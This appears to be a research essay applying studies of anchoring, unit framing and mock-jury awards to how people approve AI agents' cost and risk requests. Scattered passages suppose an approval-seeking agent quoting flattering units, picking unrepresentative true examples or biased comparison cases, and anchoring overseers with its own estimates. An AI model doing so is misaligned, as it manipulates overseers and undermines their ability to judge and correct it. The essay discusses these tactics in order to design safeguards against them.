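Toma and Bell asked another 250 members of the public how much a programme's valuation should change when its impact grows tenfold, and the most common answer was tenfold. Participants also predicted that other people's valuations would rise about ninefold, but an elasticity of 0.21 implies a rise of only about 60%. Most people apparently want to respond to scale but don't realise how little they do.

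But a policymaker could have good reasons to depart from proportionality. She might put a fixed value on trying something new, or doubt that a programme will work as well for a million people as it did for a thousand, though the instructions told participants to assume it would. Her unaided answer can't have been a firm preference if a change of layout nearly doubles her elasticity. But her answer with the aid isn't necessarily right either, because the aid may have just drawn her attention to whatever its designer chose to count.

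The Impact Calculator weights all person-years equally. Toma and Bell found some signs that the aids made policymakers more sensitive to how long effects lasted in programmes where duration mattered less, such as those meant to raise a child's test scores, though the result could be due to chance. An overseer who sees "cost per service protected" might start to treat a payment service and an internal lunch menu as equals. For questions of value, choosing what to include in the calculation is part of the decision, and the overseer should be able to change what is included.

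### Splitting a quantity into factors

Listing the parts of a quantity is evidently not enough if they aren't also multiplied. The policymakers who had no calculator saw every factor they needed in a short list. If they had multiplied the factors and valued the result proportionally, the elasticity of their valuations would have been 1 for each factor. It was 0.58 for how long the effects lasted, 0.24 for the number of people reached and 0.23 for the type of outcome.

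The engineer in the invented example is in the same position. Her message gives a failure chance of 1 in 20,000 per run and 400 runs a day, but she has to work out that this means about seven failures a year. An AI system can do that multiplication for her with no risk of imposing its values.

The overseer may also have to estimate some of the factors. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that splitting a quantity into factors improved people's estimates when the quantity was extreme and they were very unsure of it. For more ordinary quantities, splitting them often made the estimates worse.

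The arithmetic of log errors helps to explain why splitting can go either way:

log error of a product = sum of the log errors of its factors

Someone who overestimates one factor tenfold and underestimates another tenfold gets the product right. If she overestimates three factors twofold each, her product is eight times too high. On a log scale, the biases add up, and so do the noise variances when the errors are independent.

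Suppose an overseer's direct guesses at the yearly harm from a tool are typically wrong by a factor of about 30, or 1.5 on the log scale. She could instead estimate three quantities and multiply them: the number of failures, the number of services each failure affects, and the cost per service. This table shows the typical error of the product if none of her estimates is biased.

| Typical error in each factor | Relationship between the errors | Typical error in the product |
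|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (0.5 on the log scale) | independent | 7-fold |
| 3-fold | all in the same direction | 30-fold |
| 10-fold (1 on the log scale) | independent | 54-fold |

Splitting helps a lot in the first case, makes no difference in the second and does harm in the third. With three independent and equally uncertain factors, splitting neither helps nor hurts her when each estimate is typically off by a factor of about 7. This fits MacGregor and Armstrong's result. Someone whose direct guess is already within a factor of 3 has little to gain from making three separate estimates, because each can add its own error.

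Splitting a quantity into factors helps less when the errors in the factors go in the same direction. If the engineer pictures a mild outage, she will probably underestimate both the number of services and the cost per service. Asking different people to estimate different factors would make the errors more independent. Splitting also won't correct shrinkage if she pulls every factor towards what she expects by the same proportion, because the product then shrinks as much as a direct guess would.

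Splitting a quantity is most useful when some of the factors are known. The cost of the engineer's test is 64 GPUs × 12 hours × the hourly price of a GPU. The request includes the first two, so she can only be wrong about the price. If the price is $3 and she guesses $10, her total is $7,680 instead of $2,304. That is too high by a factor of about 3, which is very good for someone who has never paid for a GPU. The system could also look up the price so that she doesn't have to guess it.

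### Comparisons with familiar things

A writer can also compare a number with something readers know. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) tested sentences that made such comparisons using ratios, ranks and changes of unit. In three experiments with over 3,200 participants, the sentences helped people recall numbers they had read, estimate numbers they hadn't read, and notice numbers the experimenters had altered. *Improving Comprehension of Measurements Using Concrete Re-Expression Strategies* (Hullman, Kim and colleagues, 2018) put the gains in recall and estimation at roughly 10 to 15%.

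The result on error detection is relevant to the two figures for compiler errors in the Bun port. A total of 16,000 errors is about one for every 33 lines of the original code, and 1,600 is about one for every 335. A programmer is much more likely to have a view on which of these rates is plausible than on which total is.

Hullman and colleagues then compared two kinds of help by asking 120 people to estimate the weight or size of products, such as a grand piano, with a slider. Some saw familiar objects about as heavy or as large as their guess, just as a toolbox and a microwave might illustrate "28 pounds". Others saw their guess as a multiple of one object, just as 3 feet might be described as twice the height of a single bed. Guesses were off by an average of 35% without help, 28.5% with similar objects and 34.7% with multiples.

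Multiples didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because the multiple changed every time they moved the slider and they had to interpret it again. But when Hullman and colleagues showed people news articles with both kinds of comparison, the readers rated the two kinds of article about equally helpful, roughly two points higher on a seven-point scale than articles without comparisons. An AI developer who picks comparisons by asking overseers which ones they like could easily end up with ones that don't improve accuracy.

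The slider also never went beyond five times the true value, so participants couldn't overestimate by orders of magnitude. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether familiar objects would help someone whose estimate is off by a factor of a thousand.

Good comparisons need little arithmetic. Goldstein, who worked on several of these experiments, gives the example of a population that could be described as "roughly the population of California" or "roughly 10 times the population of Oklahoma". The two descriptions are about equally accurate, but the first is better, even for a reader from Oklahoma. In *To Put That in Perspective*, Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) developed a method for choosing such comparisons for the areas and populations of countries, and readers still benefited six weeks later.

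Rounding numbers also helps people remember their approximate size. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, gave people news stories with either round or precise numbers. Readers of the round numbers later approximated the precise values better than readers who had seen those values. A reviewer may therefore remember the size of the Bun port better if she reads "about half a million lines" than if she reads "535,496 lines".

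### Comparisons written by machines

Software has been able to write comparisons since at least 2016. In *How Much is 131 Million Dollars?* (2016), Chaganty and Liang multiplied facts from a small database to match a given number, and a neural network put the result into words. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, by Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), used a language model to search more than 10,000 candidates drawn from Wikipedia for comparisons that suited the surrounding text. *Beyond Numbers* (2024) used generative AI to create the analogies.

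Cao and colleagues asked 62 people to act as editors of newspaper articles. For each dollar amount, they could add the language model's comparison, one suggested by online workers, a plain per-person figure, or nothing. They chose the language model's comparison and the per-person figure 24% of the time each, and the workers' comparison 17% of the time. They chose per-person figures more often for larger amounts. The study measured what people would add to an article, not what readers understood. This is a serious limit because perceived helpfulness matched accuracy poorly in Hullman and colleagues' work.

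A system that writes comparisons also has to get the sizes right. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that language models' internal states encoded the sizes of numbers well, but that the models did only slightly better than chance when asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger. Further training improved their accuracy, and stronger models may not have the problem. It is still safer to let ordinary code do the conversion and use the language model for the wording.

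### Units that make a cost feel small

Whoever chooses the unit can also make a cost feel trivial or alarming. Sumner's bill of $165,000 for the Bun port comes to $15,000 a day, 31 cents a line, or less than a cent for each download in a typical month. All of these figures are correct, but an AI agent rewarded in training for getting approvals might learn to quote the smallest.

The rescaling experiments mostly don't address this problem, because they tested whether people could tell costs apart. If both programmes in a pair have per-person prices, any feeling that a few dollars is nothing applies to both and cancels out, but it would still affect an overseer who judges one request at a time. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues raise the possibility that smaller numbers change how people see a programme's benefits, but leave it to future research.

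The best direct evidence comes from *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), which surveyed 1,713 US local government employees. Participants compared pairs of invented programmes in tables with 15 lines of information, and said which, if any, they would recommend. It made little difference whether the table gave a programme's cost as a total, per participant, or as a ratio of benefits to costs. This is mildly reassuring, but cost was only one of the 15 lines and had a modest influence in any form. It would be much more prominent in a short approval request.

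The wording of benefits mattered more. Programmes with large effects were over 10 percentage points more likely to be recommended when the table gave the effect as a percentage change than when it used percentage points or standard deviations. In the housing version, for example, the town's eviction rate was 6% and the standard deviation across similar cities was 3 percentage points, so a fall of half a standard deviation was a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or 25%. The 25% figure sounds more impressive. An agent could use the same trick on a risk, since "this update doubles the failure rate" and "this update adds one failure in 20,000 runs" can describe the same change.

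Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Putting scientific results in perspective*, found that people can greatly overestimate how well a treatment works when they see only the average difference between groups, and that adding confidence intervals can make this worse.

A better safeguard is to match the unit to the decision. A cost per household is useful to a voter because it's close to what her own household might pay. The engineer is approving the whole bill, so she learns little from a cost per download about what she is agreeing to. Failures per year also suit her decision better than failures per run. Costs and benefits need the same denominator. If an agent gave the cost of the port per download but its benefit as a total, it would understate the cost relative to the benefit by a factor of 22 million.

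An organisation could also fix one unit for all requests in advance, so that an agent can't pick a flattering unit for each. This would preserve the ratios between requests, where the ranking experiments showed gains. But a fixed unit can still make every request look small, so the overseer also needs to see the total.

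## Laboratory experiments on whether a reference fact informs or distorts

Someone who knows that a GPU test will cost $2,304 still needs a reference fact to compare it with, such as what a similar test cost last month. If her next estimate improves after she reads that fact, she may have learned something about what computing costs. Or she may have only moved her estimate towards the number she just read, which she would have done even if that number were wrong. Psychologists call a number that pulls estimates towards it an anchor.

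It is often hard to tell whether people have learned from reference facts or have all drifted towards the same set of numbers. In *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*, studying the populations of some countries improved students' estimates for others. The students who had overestimated most lowered their estimates most, and those who had underestimated most raised them most. That looks like learning, but drift would produce the same pattern.

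The students' rankings of the countries don't show whether the reference fact informed or distorted their estimates either. The correlation between their ranking and the true one rose only from 0.40 to 0.43. A student's ranking would stay the same whether her estimates drifted towards a number or she realised they were all too high and divided them by the same amount.

### Separating learning from drift

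Suppose an engineer guesses that a large job costs $50,000 and a small one $2,000, and then finds out that the large job cost $10,000. This figure is below her guess for the large job but above her guess for the small one. If she drifts towards it, her estimate for the small job will rise. If she concludes that she has been overestimating prices fivefold, she will lower it to $400. In symbols:

drift: new log estimate = (1 − *a*) × old log estimate + *a* × log(fact)

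learning: new log estimate = old log estimate + log(fact) − log(her estimate for the fact's own item)

Here *a* is the strength of the anchor, from 0 to 1. If *a* is 0.3, drift takes her from $2,000 to about $3,200.

Brown and Siegler used this conflict in *Seeds Aren't Anchors* (2001). They chose facts whose values were lower than participants' estimates for those items but higher than their estimates for the items without facts. Estimates for the items without facts fell, as learning predicts. Drift alone can't explain the fall, though it may have made the fall smaller.

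Brown and Siegler had also found, in 1996, that studying 24 populations helped participants as much four months later as it did immediately afterwards, even though they had forgotten the specific populations. By contrast, Toma and Bell's policymakers lost the benefit of their decision aids as soon as they judged without them. Teaching overseers some typical costs may therefore help for longer than changing the layout of a request. But GPU prices change faster than populations, so an engineer who learned them two years ago may still believe figures that are now wrong.

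### True facts that make judgments worse

People can also learn the wrong lesson from true facts. In a second experiment in *Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation*, students tended to believe that European countries have large populations and Asian countries small ones. A group that studied only true populations that fitted this belief became worse at ranking countries by population, while a group that studied only ones that contradicted it became better.

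An AI agent could mislead an overseer in the same way without giving her any false numbers. If she already thinks that changes to shared libraries are harmless, three real examples of harmless changes will strengthen that belief. The examples need to be representative of all such changes, and she can't check that they are if the agent chose them.

Schweickart (2015), in *Information Uptake*, ranked 100 countries by population, divided them into ten blocks of ten, and took one country from each block. He did this twice, to get one set whose populations people usually estimate well and another that they estimate badly. Both sets improved estimates for other countries by about the same amount. An organisation could copy this method for GPU jobs by ranking past jobs by cost and showing overseers one from each tenth of the list.

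### Facts from a source people doubt

Schweickart gave 270 students the true populations of ten countries but varied where he said the numbers came from. When he said they came from an almanac, nearly all of the students' later estimates for those countries matched the numbers. About 80% matched when he attributed the numbers to a student in the top 5% for accuracy, and about 40% when he attributed them to an average student.

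Estimates for the 40 countries that weren't on the list improved by about the same amount in all three groups, so the source made no clear difference to them. People apparently drew general lessons from numbers that they were often unwilling to copy. This may help if the numbers are right, as they always were in this experiment. If an agent's reference fact is wrong, a label such as "unverified" might stop an overseer from repeating it but still leave her with a false idea of what jobs cost.

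In two further experiments, with 180 and 224 students, Schweickart looked separately at people who rejected at least half of the numbers. Their estimates for other countries didn't improve, however far off they had been at first. He takes this as evidence that people control what they learn from a number and that mere exposure doesn't contaminate their judgment. But only about 7% of the students were in this group, and he didn't assign them to it. Some may have retyped their earlier answers for every country, which would produce the same result.

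### How strongly an anchor pulls

In the standard anchoring experiment, participants say whether a quantity is above or below a given number and then estimate the quantity. *The Role of Context-Driven Response Bias on the Standard Anchoring Effect* (Tam, 2014) discusses an influential 1995 version by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, who took their high and low anchors from the 85th and 15th percentiles of estimates by people who had seen no anchor.

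For the length of the Mississippi, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 miles after a low anchor and 1,500 miles after a high one. The river is about 2,340 miles long, so the high anchor made people more accurate. An anchor pulls estimates towards itself, so whether it does harm depends on where it lies relative to the true value.

Jacowitz and Kahneman also found that 27% of answers put the quantity above the high anchor, although only 15% of estimates made without an anchor had been that high. They concluded that the anchor had changed what people believed. Tam suggests instead that people who are unsure try to answer "greater" and "less" about equally often. In her experiment, participants answered "greater" more often on the items of interest when the surrounding items had led them to give that answer less often. An overseer who works through a queue might balance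 "approve" and "reject" in the same way, though Tam didn't test anything like that.

The effect replicates well. The Many Labs project, in which teams around the world repeated 13 well-known psychology experiments, gave about 5,000 people four estimation problems. The researchers told participants whether the population of Chicago, for example, was above or below the anchor, instead of asking them. The anchors still had a clear effect, although the gaps between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups were smaller than in 1995.

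Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results from the literature in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect remained large after they corrected for publication bias. It was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, measured a different dimension from the estimate, or merely happened to be nearby. So the ticket number on a request probably won't change the engineer's estimate of its cost much, but last month's bill might.

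*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested such differences directly on 1,968 people. Anchors that carried less information about the answer had weaker effects, and people who felt they knew more about the subject shifted their estimates less. This is partly reasonable, since people should give a number more weight when it seems informative and they know little themselves. It also means that the overseers who most need a reference fact are the easiest to mislead with a bad one.

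Extreme anchors had stronger effects in the metastudy, which makes it harder to call people's responses to them sensible. Tam reviews earlier work in which people often rejected implausible anchors and formed their own estimates. These findings could both be true if an anchor's effect grows as it becomes more extreme, until people stop believing it. An overseer with no sense of scale might believe even very extreme anchors. For example, an engineer who would believe any price from $100 to $1 million for a job has no reason to reject an anchor of $900,000.

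### Larger quantities and several anchors

Anchors also have larger effects on larger quantities. Lee and Morewedge (2021), in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*, found this in 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, who judged quantities such as hotel prices, doughnut prices and the number of dots in a display. They suggest that people's impressions of large quantities are noisier, so a wider range of answers seems plausible and an anchor can shift their answers further. They also compared relevant anchors with irrelevant ones and found that noise amplified an existing bias but didn't produce anchoring by itself.

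This doesn't necessarily mean that anchors cause larger log errors for larger quantities. Suppose an engineer finds any estimate plausible if it is between half and twice the true cost. Her range is $500 to $2,000 for a $1,000 job and $50,000 to $200,000 for a $100,000 job. An anchor at the top of the range could mislead her by $1,000 on the first job and $100,000 on the second, but both errors are a factor of two.

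A number can influence people's estimates even when they see many others. In *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021), participants compared thirteen objects with thirteen random anchors on the same scale. The anchor paired with each object still influenced their later estimate for that object. An overseer could therefore learn what is normal from a list of reference facts and still be anchored by a number attached to each request on the list, such as the agent's estimate of its cost.

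### Why people don't move far enough

The oldest explanation of anchoring is that people start from the anchor, adjust in steps, and stop as soon as they reach an answer that seems plausible. If so, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time in any.

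The most convincing of these studies used questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman and presented each anchor as another participant's answer. People under time pressure responded in about 4 seconds, compared with 10 for the others, but the anchors affected both groups about equally. In the study of river lengths, people with a time limit reported feeling no more hurried than people without one, so its null result is less informative.

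Distraction may strengthen anchoring more than haste does. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that anchors had stronger effects on people doing another mental task at the same time, though earlier replications with 657 participants found no such difference. If the newer result holds, letting a reviewer finish her other work first might help, while giving her ten more seconds won't help much.

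The answer format may matter too. Röseler and colleagues found mixed or no anchoring in the two studies where they replaced the number box with a visual scale or a choice between two answers. One of these studies had only 60 participants, and the tasks differed in other ways, so this is a weak reason to give overseers a slider.

People may also stay near an anchor because a large adjustment feels extreme. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons, in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, ran seven studies with 5,279 participants. In one, participants saw an expert's prediction of the total points in a basketball game and could adjust it up to a limit set by the last digit of their phone number. When the limit was 6 points, 44% of participants adjusted by the full 6, but when it was 15, 57% adjusted by at least 6. Participants knew the limit was arbitrary, and the payment scheme gave those with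 the lower limit more reason to adjust all the way to it.

Six points is about 3% of a typical total, so these participants' corrections were tiny compared with those an overseer may need to make. If people hesitate to move by 3%, they may hesitate far more to tell an agent that its estimate is a hundred times too low. A form that lets the overseer change the agent's figure by at most a factor of two would make this worse and would rule out the right answer.

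### Estimating home energy use

Home energy is a useful comparison because people use appliances every day but few have a feel for watt-hours. Researchers asked 1,645 people online to estimate how much electricity 36 appliances use in an hour. Without help, people overestimated appliances that use little and underestimated those that use a lot. Their estimates had an elasticity of 0.31 with respect to actual use.

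Some participants saw facts from both ends of the scale, including that a phone charger typically uses 5 watt-hours and a clothes dryer 4,000. Others read a rule of thumb, which was that large appliances that mainly heat or cool use much more energy than people think. The researchers then split the elasticity into two parts:

elasticity = correlation between estimates and true values × (spread of estimates / spread of true values)

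The correlation and the ratio of spreads are both calculated on a logarithmic scale. The correlation mostly reflects whether people know which appliances use more energy, and the ratio of spreads reflects how much of the scale their estimates cover. The last column of the table shows how far apart people would place two appliances whose energy use actually differs by a factor of 1,000.

| Information | Elasticity | Correlation | Ratio of spreads | Estimated difference |
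|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 9 times |
| Rule of thumb | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 12 times |
| Facts from both ends | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 21 times |

People who got both kinds of help did best, with an elasticity of 0.48.

The facts made people spread their estimates out, whereas drift towards a single number would have bunched them together. People may have drifted towards 5 for small appliances and towards 4,000 for large ones, but they would first have had to judge which appliances belonged near which number, and that is already a sensible use of the facts.

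The rule of thumb improved estimates less than the facts did, but it improved decisions more. Participants chose which of two changes would save more energy, such as drying laundry on a line or replacing 20 hours of television with reading a book. Without help they were right 60% of the time. The rule of thumb improved their choices slightly, while the facts produced no significant improvement. This makes sense because choosing the better of two options only requires knowing their order. Likewise, an overseer deciding which of two jobs to cut may get more from a rule about what makes jobs expensive, while one approving a bill needs to know actual prices.

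### When a reference fact helps

**Spread.** The energy researchers also found that a fact from only the high end raised estimates overall, without correcting the overestimates for small appliances. Estimates that are too close together can explain this without drift. Suppose an overseer shrinks her estimates towards $1,000, so that she puts a $100,000 job at $10,000 and a $10 job at $100. She learns the true cost of the large job, reasonably concludes that her estimates are ten times too low, and raises the small job to $1,000, which is a hundred times too high instead of ten. If she had also learned the true cost of the small job, she could have seen that her estimates were too close together. Giving facts from both ends has direct experimental support, at least for appliances.

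People were given 10 or 24 facts in the learning experiments, but they get only one number per question in the standard anchoring experiment. These experiments also differ in whether the numbers are true, whether they concern the item itself, and what people know about their source, so the number of facts may not explain why people learned in one case and were biased in the other. The energy participants improved with only a few facts. The idea that a longer list protects people from drift is therefore an inference, and Bahník's thirteen anchors are a reason to doubt it.

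Experiments that directly tested the effect of relevance found that people give less weight to numbers that seem uninformative. This protects an overseer from random numbers, but not from facts that are true and relevant yet unrepresentative. An agent seeking approval would have most reason to choose facts of that kind.

Brown and Siegler's participants made estimates before they saw any facts, whereas people in standard anchoring experiments usually don't. Making a first estimate could help an overseer notice how wrong she was, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. A first estimate doesn't seem essential, since the energy researchers found gains by comparing people who had seen the facts with others who hadn't.

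In his third experiment, Schweickart tested whether seeing their first estimate affects how people revise it. Students who could see only the ten populations kept their earlier answer 7% of the time. Those who could see only their earlier answer kept it 30% of the time, and seeing it made their final estimates less accurate. An organisation that wants an independent first estimate could record it and then hide it while the overseer revises. Hiding it makes sense if the reference facts are reliable, but if they might be wrong, the overseer's attachment to her own estimate gives her some protection against them.

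The Many Labs results show that telling people whether the true value is above or below an anchor doesn't remove the anchor's pull, and the metastudy found that such information had little or no effect. But an overseer who is told how far off her own estimate was can apply the correction to other jobs. The 2001 experiment suggests that people do this, but it doesn't show that they need to be told their errors explicitly. To find out, an organisation could give two groups of reviewers the same past costs, show only one group its log errors, and then compare the groups' estimates for new jobs.

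## Mock-jury experiments on turning severity into dollars

Jurors often have to name a sum for which no true figure exists, whereas researchers can check an estimate of a country's population or a dryer's energy use. In American civil trials, jurors may set punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish a defendant for outrageous conduct and deter others from it. The sums can be hard to explain. In 1996 the US Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $2 million, 500 times the buyer's compensation, against BMW for selling a repainted car as new.

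A juror is in much the same position as an overseer who has to decide how much to spend to prevent an outage. Jurors are lay people who usually see one case. Most of them agree on how badly the defendant behaved, but they have to express that judgment on a scale they have never used and that has no upper limit. Lawyers also worry that jurors could be steered. Sunstein and colleagues note that American courts have long barred anyone from telling jurors what other juries awarded, mostly because the figures might prejudice them.

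### The same cases in ratings and in dollars

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) gives the technical account of the experiment that Sunstein and colleagues used to argue that jurors have private units. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each participant read ten short cases in which an injured customer had sued a company and already won $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in some cases, the severity of the injury, for a total of 28 versions.

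One group of participants rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another group used the same scale to rate how severely the company should be punished, and a third group set punitive damages in dollars.

People from very different backgrounds ranked the cases in almost the same order. Across the 28 versions, men's average punishment ratings correlated at 0.97 with women's, and the richest income group's ratings correlated at 0.99 with the poorest group's. Women were slightly more severe, by about 0.4 points. Individuals within each group still disagreed.

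The researchers then estimated how much a verdict would depend on who happened to be on the jury. For each of the 28 versions, they drew 12 answers at random and treated the median as a jury's verdict. They repeated this to get 60 sets of verdicts and calculated the correlation between every pair of sets. They also tried larger juries.

| What jurors were asked for | Typical correlation, 12-person juries | Typical correlation, 30-person juries |
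|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Two groups of thirty people naming dollar amounts agreed with each other less than two groups of twelve people giving ratings did. An organisation could therefore make judgments more consistent by asking reviewers for ratings instead of dollar amounts than by increasing the number of reviewers from twelve to thirty.

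The punishment ratings also predicted the community's preferred award better than dollar verdicts did. Sunstein and colleagues measured that preference as the median of all the dollar answers to each version. The verdicts of 12-person dollar juries had a correlation of 0.69 with this median, compared with 0.77 for punishment juries, who never named a sum.

This table shows what the disagreement would mean for a medium-sized company in four of the cases, each labelled with the injured customer's name.

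| Case | Average punishment rating | Median award | Range covering 95% of simulated juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan (more severe injury) | 5.03 | $900,000 | $200,000 to $3 million |
| Susan | 3.03 | $225,000 | $50,000 to $800,000 |
| Carl | 2.78 | $155,000 | $15,000 to $375,000 |
| Jack (more severe injury) | 1.07 | $45,000 | $0 to $225,000 |

In Carl's case, one jury could easily award 25 times as much as another after reading the same facts.

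Sunstein and colleagues argue that unclear instructions to jurors are not the cause of erratic awards, because people agreed well on punishment even when their instructions were general. On their account, the clearer instructions that judges and commentators often ask for would not address the cause. Similarly, an organisation whose reviewers disagree about how much to spend on preventing outages might need to ask them a different question instead of writing longer guidelines.

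Reviewers may not agree with each other as closely as these jurors did. Most people feel strongly and similarly about a company that injures its customers, but engineers may not have such a clear sense of how bad it is when 1,200 services go down. Sunstein and colleagues warn that the agreement might not extend to other kinds of lawsuit, such as those about discrimination.

Exxon paid for the experiment while it was contesting a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so it stood to gain from evidence that juries are erratic. Sunstein and colleagues state that the company bears no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. When the Supreme Court decided Exxon's case in 2008, it declined to rely on research the company had funded, although it too complained about the "stark unpredictability" of punitive awards. The funding is a good reason to want evidence from other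 researchers, but it doesn't explain why participants who used one answer format agreed with each other so much more than those who used another.

### Converting ratings into dollars

If jurors agree on severity but not on sums, a court could ask them only how severely to punish the defendant and then use a preset formula to convert the answer into dollars. To test this, Sunstein and colleagues fitted a curve relating each version's average punishment rating to its median award. They fitted separate curves for medium and large companies because participants gave both the same punishment ratings but awarded about twice as much against large companies (an average of $1.01 million, compared with $526,000).

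The curve relating ratings to awards has to be steep, because between Carl's case and Joan's the rating less than doubles but the median award rises almost sixfold. Sunstein and colleagues used power functions, in which the award is proportional to the rating raised to some fixed power.

Sunstein and colleagues measured how far each simulated jury's award fell from the community's median. In the typical case, the error was 2.18 times as large when jurors named a dollar amount as when they rated punishment and the formula converted their ratings into dollars. The formula was more accurate in 25 of the 28 versions. In Joan's case against a medium-sized company, it cut the typical error from about $913,000 to $402,000. They fitted and tested the formula on the same cases, so it would probably be somewhat less accurate on new ones.

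The formula removes much of the noise from individual juries, but not any bias that the whole community shares. If everyone names sums too small to affect a large company, the converted awards will be consistently too small. Whoever sets the formula therefore has a lot of power, and Sunstein and colleagues describe two candidates.

One option is to have the public set the conversion from ratings to dollars. Researchers would survey a large sample on a standard set of cases, perhaps every five years, and use the results to convert each jury's rating into the amount the population as a whole would award. The community would still decide the dollar amounts, but its judgments would be more predictable.

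The other candidate for turning severity into dollars is a body of experts, because ordinary people don't know what a given fine will do to a company. The jury would still decide how severe the punishment should be, and the experts would work out what sum inflicts it. AI oversight could sensibly divide labour in a similar way, with a reviewer judging how bad an outage would be and accountants working out what preventing it costs. But the experts who set the award would make value judgments too. A large award might hurt senior managers, clerical staff or customers, and the experts would have to decide whose suffering counts as punishing the company.

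Jurors might also try to influence the result if they learned the formula or suspected officials would overrule them. A juror who wants a $1 million award could rate the case a 6 when she thinks it deserves a 4. Reviewers who know which rating blocks a request could do the same.

Rating scales have another weakness that matters more for AI oversight than for juries. A scale from 0 to 6 covers everything from a nuisance to a disaster, so very serious cases bunch together at the top. If a reviewer gives a 6 to an outage that affects 12 services, she has no higher number for one that affects 1,200, and no formula can recover the difference from the ratings alone. The organisation would have to add the number of services to the formula separately, as Sunstein and colleagues did with company size.

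Sunstein and colleagues prefer that juries rank cases. The jury would read about ten example cases, without dollar amounts, and say whether its own case was better or worse than each. The case's score would be one plus the number of examples the jury judged less serious. The jury could rank its case as worse than every example, but the score wouldn't show how much worse.

The award would depend on the choice of examples. If all ten describe appalling conduct, an ordinary case of recklessness will rank near the bottom and get a small award. An AI agent that chose the past outages for a similar comparison could make its own request look safe by including only terrible ones.

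### What discussion does to a sum

The members of the simulated juries never met, and the evidence that real discussion would lead people to a sensible figure is poor.

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, had about 3,000 people deliberate in roughly 500 mock juries. Bavli and Mozer (2019), summarising the results in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, report that the juries' dollar awards were less predictable than the medians of what their members had wanted before deliberating. Deliberation also generally raised awards, especially high ones. Of the juries that awarded anything, 27% awarded at least as much as their most severe member had wanted beforehand.

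A study by Diamond, Saks and Landsman was a little more encouraging. Bavli and Mozer report the spread of its awards as a percentage of the average award. For pain and suffering, the spread was 179% among individual jurors and 146% among juries. For economic losses, such as lost wages, it was 84% among jurors and 78% among juries. Discussion reduced the spread slightly, but asking about something with a factual answer would have reduced it much more.

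If several reviewers have to name a sum, it therefore seems safer to collect their figures separately and take the median before they talk. Discussing the facts can still help, since one reviewer may know something about the code that the others don't.

### Showing jurors other awards

Information about other awards might help jurors who have to choose a dollar amount. Saks and colleagues (1997), in *Reducing Variability in Civil Jury Awards*, asked mock jurors to set awards for pain and suffering. They told some jurors the average award for the type of injury, others the range that contained 80% of such awards, and others both. Another group read about four similar cases and the awards in them.

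Sunstein and colleagues call the resulting fall in variability dramatic and compare the information to a modulus. Bavli and Mozer single out the range, the average with a range, and the examples, which reduced variability with little or no change in the size of awards. Similar context might therefore make a reviewer more consistent without pushing her verdict up or down.

Saks and colleagues also told some jurors about a cap on awards. This worked badly, sometimes making awards larger and more variable. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that a cap can act as an anchor, pulling awards up towards it. A $50,000 approval limit printed on a form could likewise raise an engineer's idea of a normal bill.

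Numbers meant to help jurors choose an award can also change its size. Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018), in *From Meaning to Money*, asked 154 lay people to recommend an award for pain and suffering in an injury case. They varied whether participants saw an anchor, how large it was, and whether it was meaningful. A large meaningful number raised awards and a small one lowered them. Awards did not differ significantly between large and small meaningless numbers, though a sample of this size could easily have missed a modest effect.

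Hans and colleagues think that jurors first decide whether an award should be low, medium or high and then look for a number to match. Their results fit this idea, since participants' sense of an award as low, medium or high fully accounted for the statistical link between how much suffering they saw and how much they awarded. The sums people considered "medium" varied the most, so two jurors who agree on a medium award can still write down very different figures.

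More numerate participants gave awards of about the same size and variability as less numerate participants did, and they found it harder to pick an exact figure. An organisation probably can't fix this kind of error by choosing reviewers who are good at arithmetic, because they still wouldn't know which sums count as medium.

### A trial with badly chosen prior awards

Critics of showing jurors prior awards mostly worry that the court will choose the wrong ones. If the earlier cases aren't comparable, jurors may agree more closely but on the wrong sum. Bavli and Mozer measured both effects together in a randomized experiment with 5,458 people and a follow-up with 2,521, all recruited online.

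Each participant read one of two cases. Some set punitive damages against a carmaker that had hidden an airbag defect, in a case where a driver had suffered a brain injury. Others set a pain-and-suffering award for a young mother who was dying of cancer because a company had dumped waste in a river. A control group saw no awards from other cases. The rest read what juries had awarded in similar cases and were told they could use or ignore this information.

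To decide what prior awards to show, Bavli and Mozer asked 400 other people to judge the cases without guidance. They centred the well-chosen awards on the median of these answers. For punitive damages, they centred the badly chosen awards on a tenth of that median.

| Prior punitive awards shown | Centre | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well chosen | $1 million | $500,000 to $1 million | $10,000 to $10 million |
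| Badly chosen | $100,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | $1,000 to $1 million |

For pain and suffering, the well-chosen awards centred on $2 million and the badly chosen ones on only $1 million. Participants saw an average, a range, or a list of five awards. In the follow-up, everyone with guidance saw a list, and the badly chosen awards were about three times too high.

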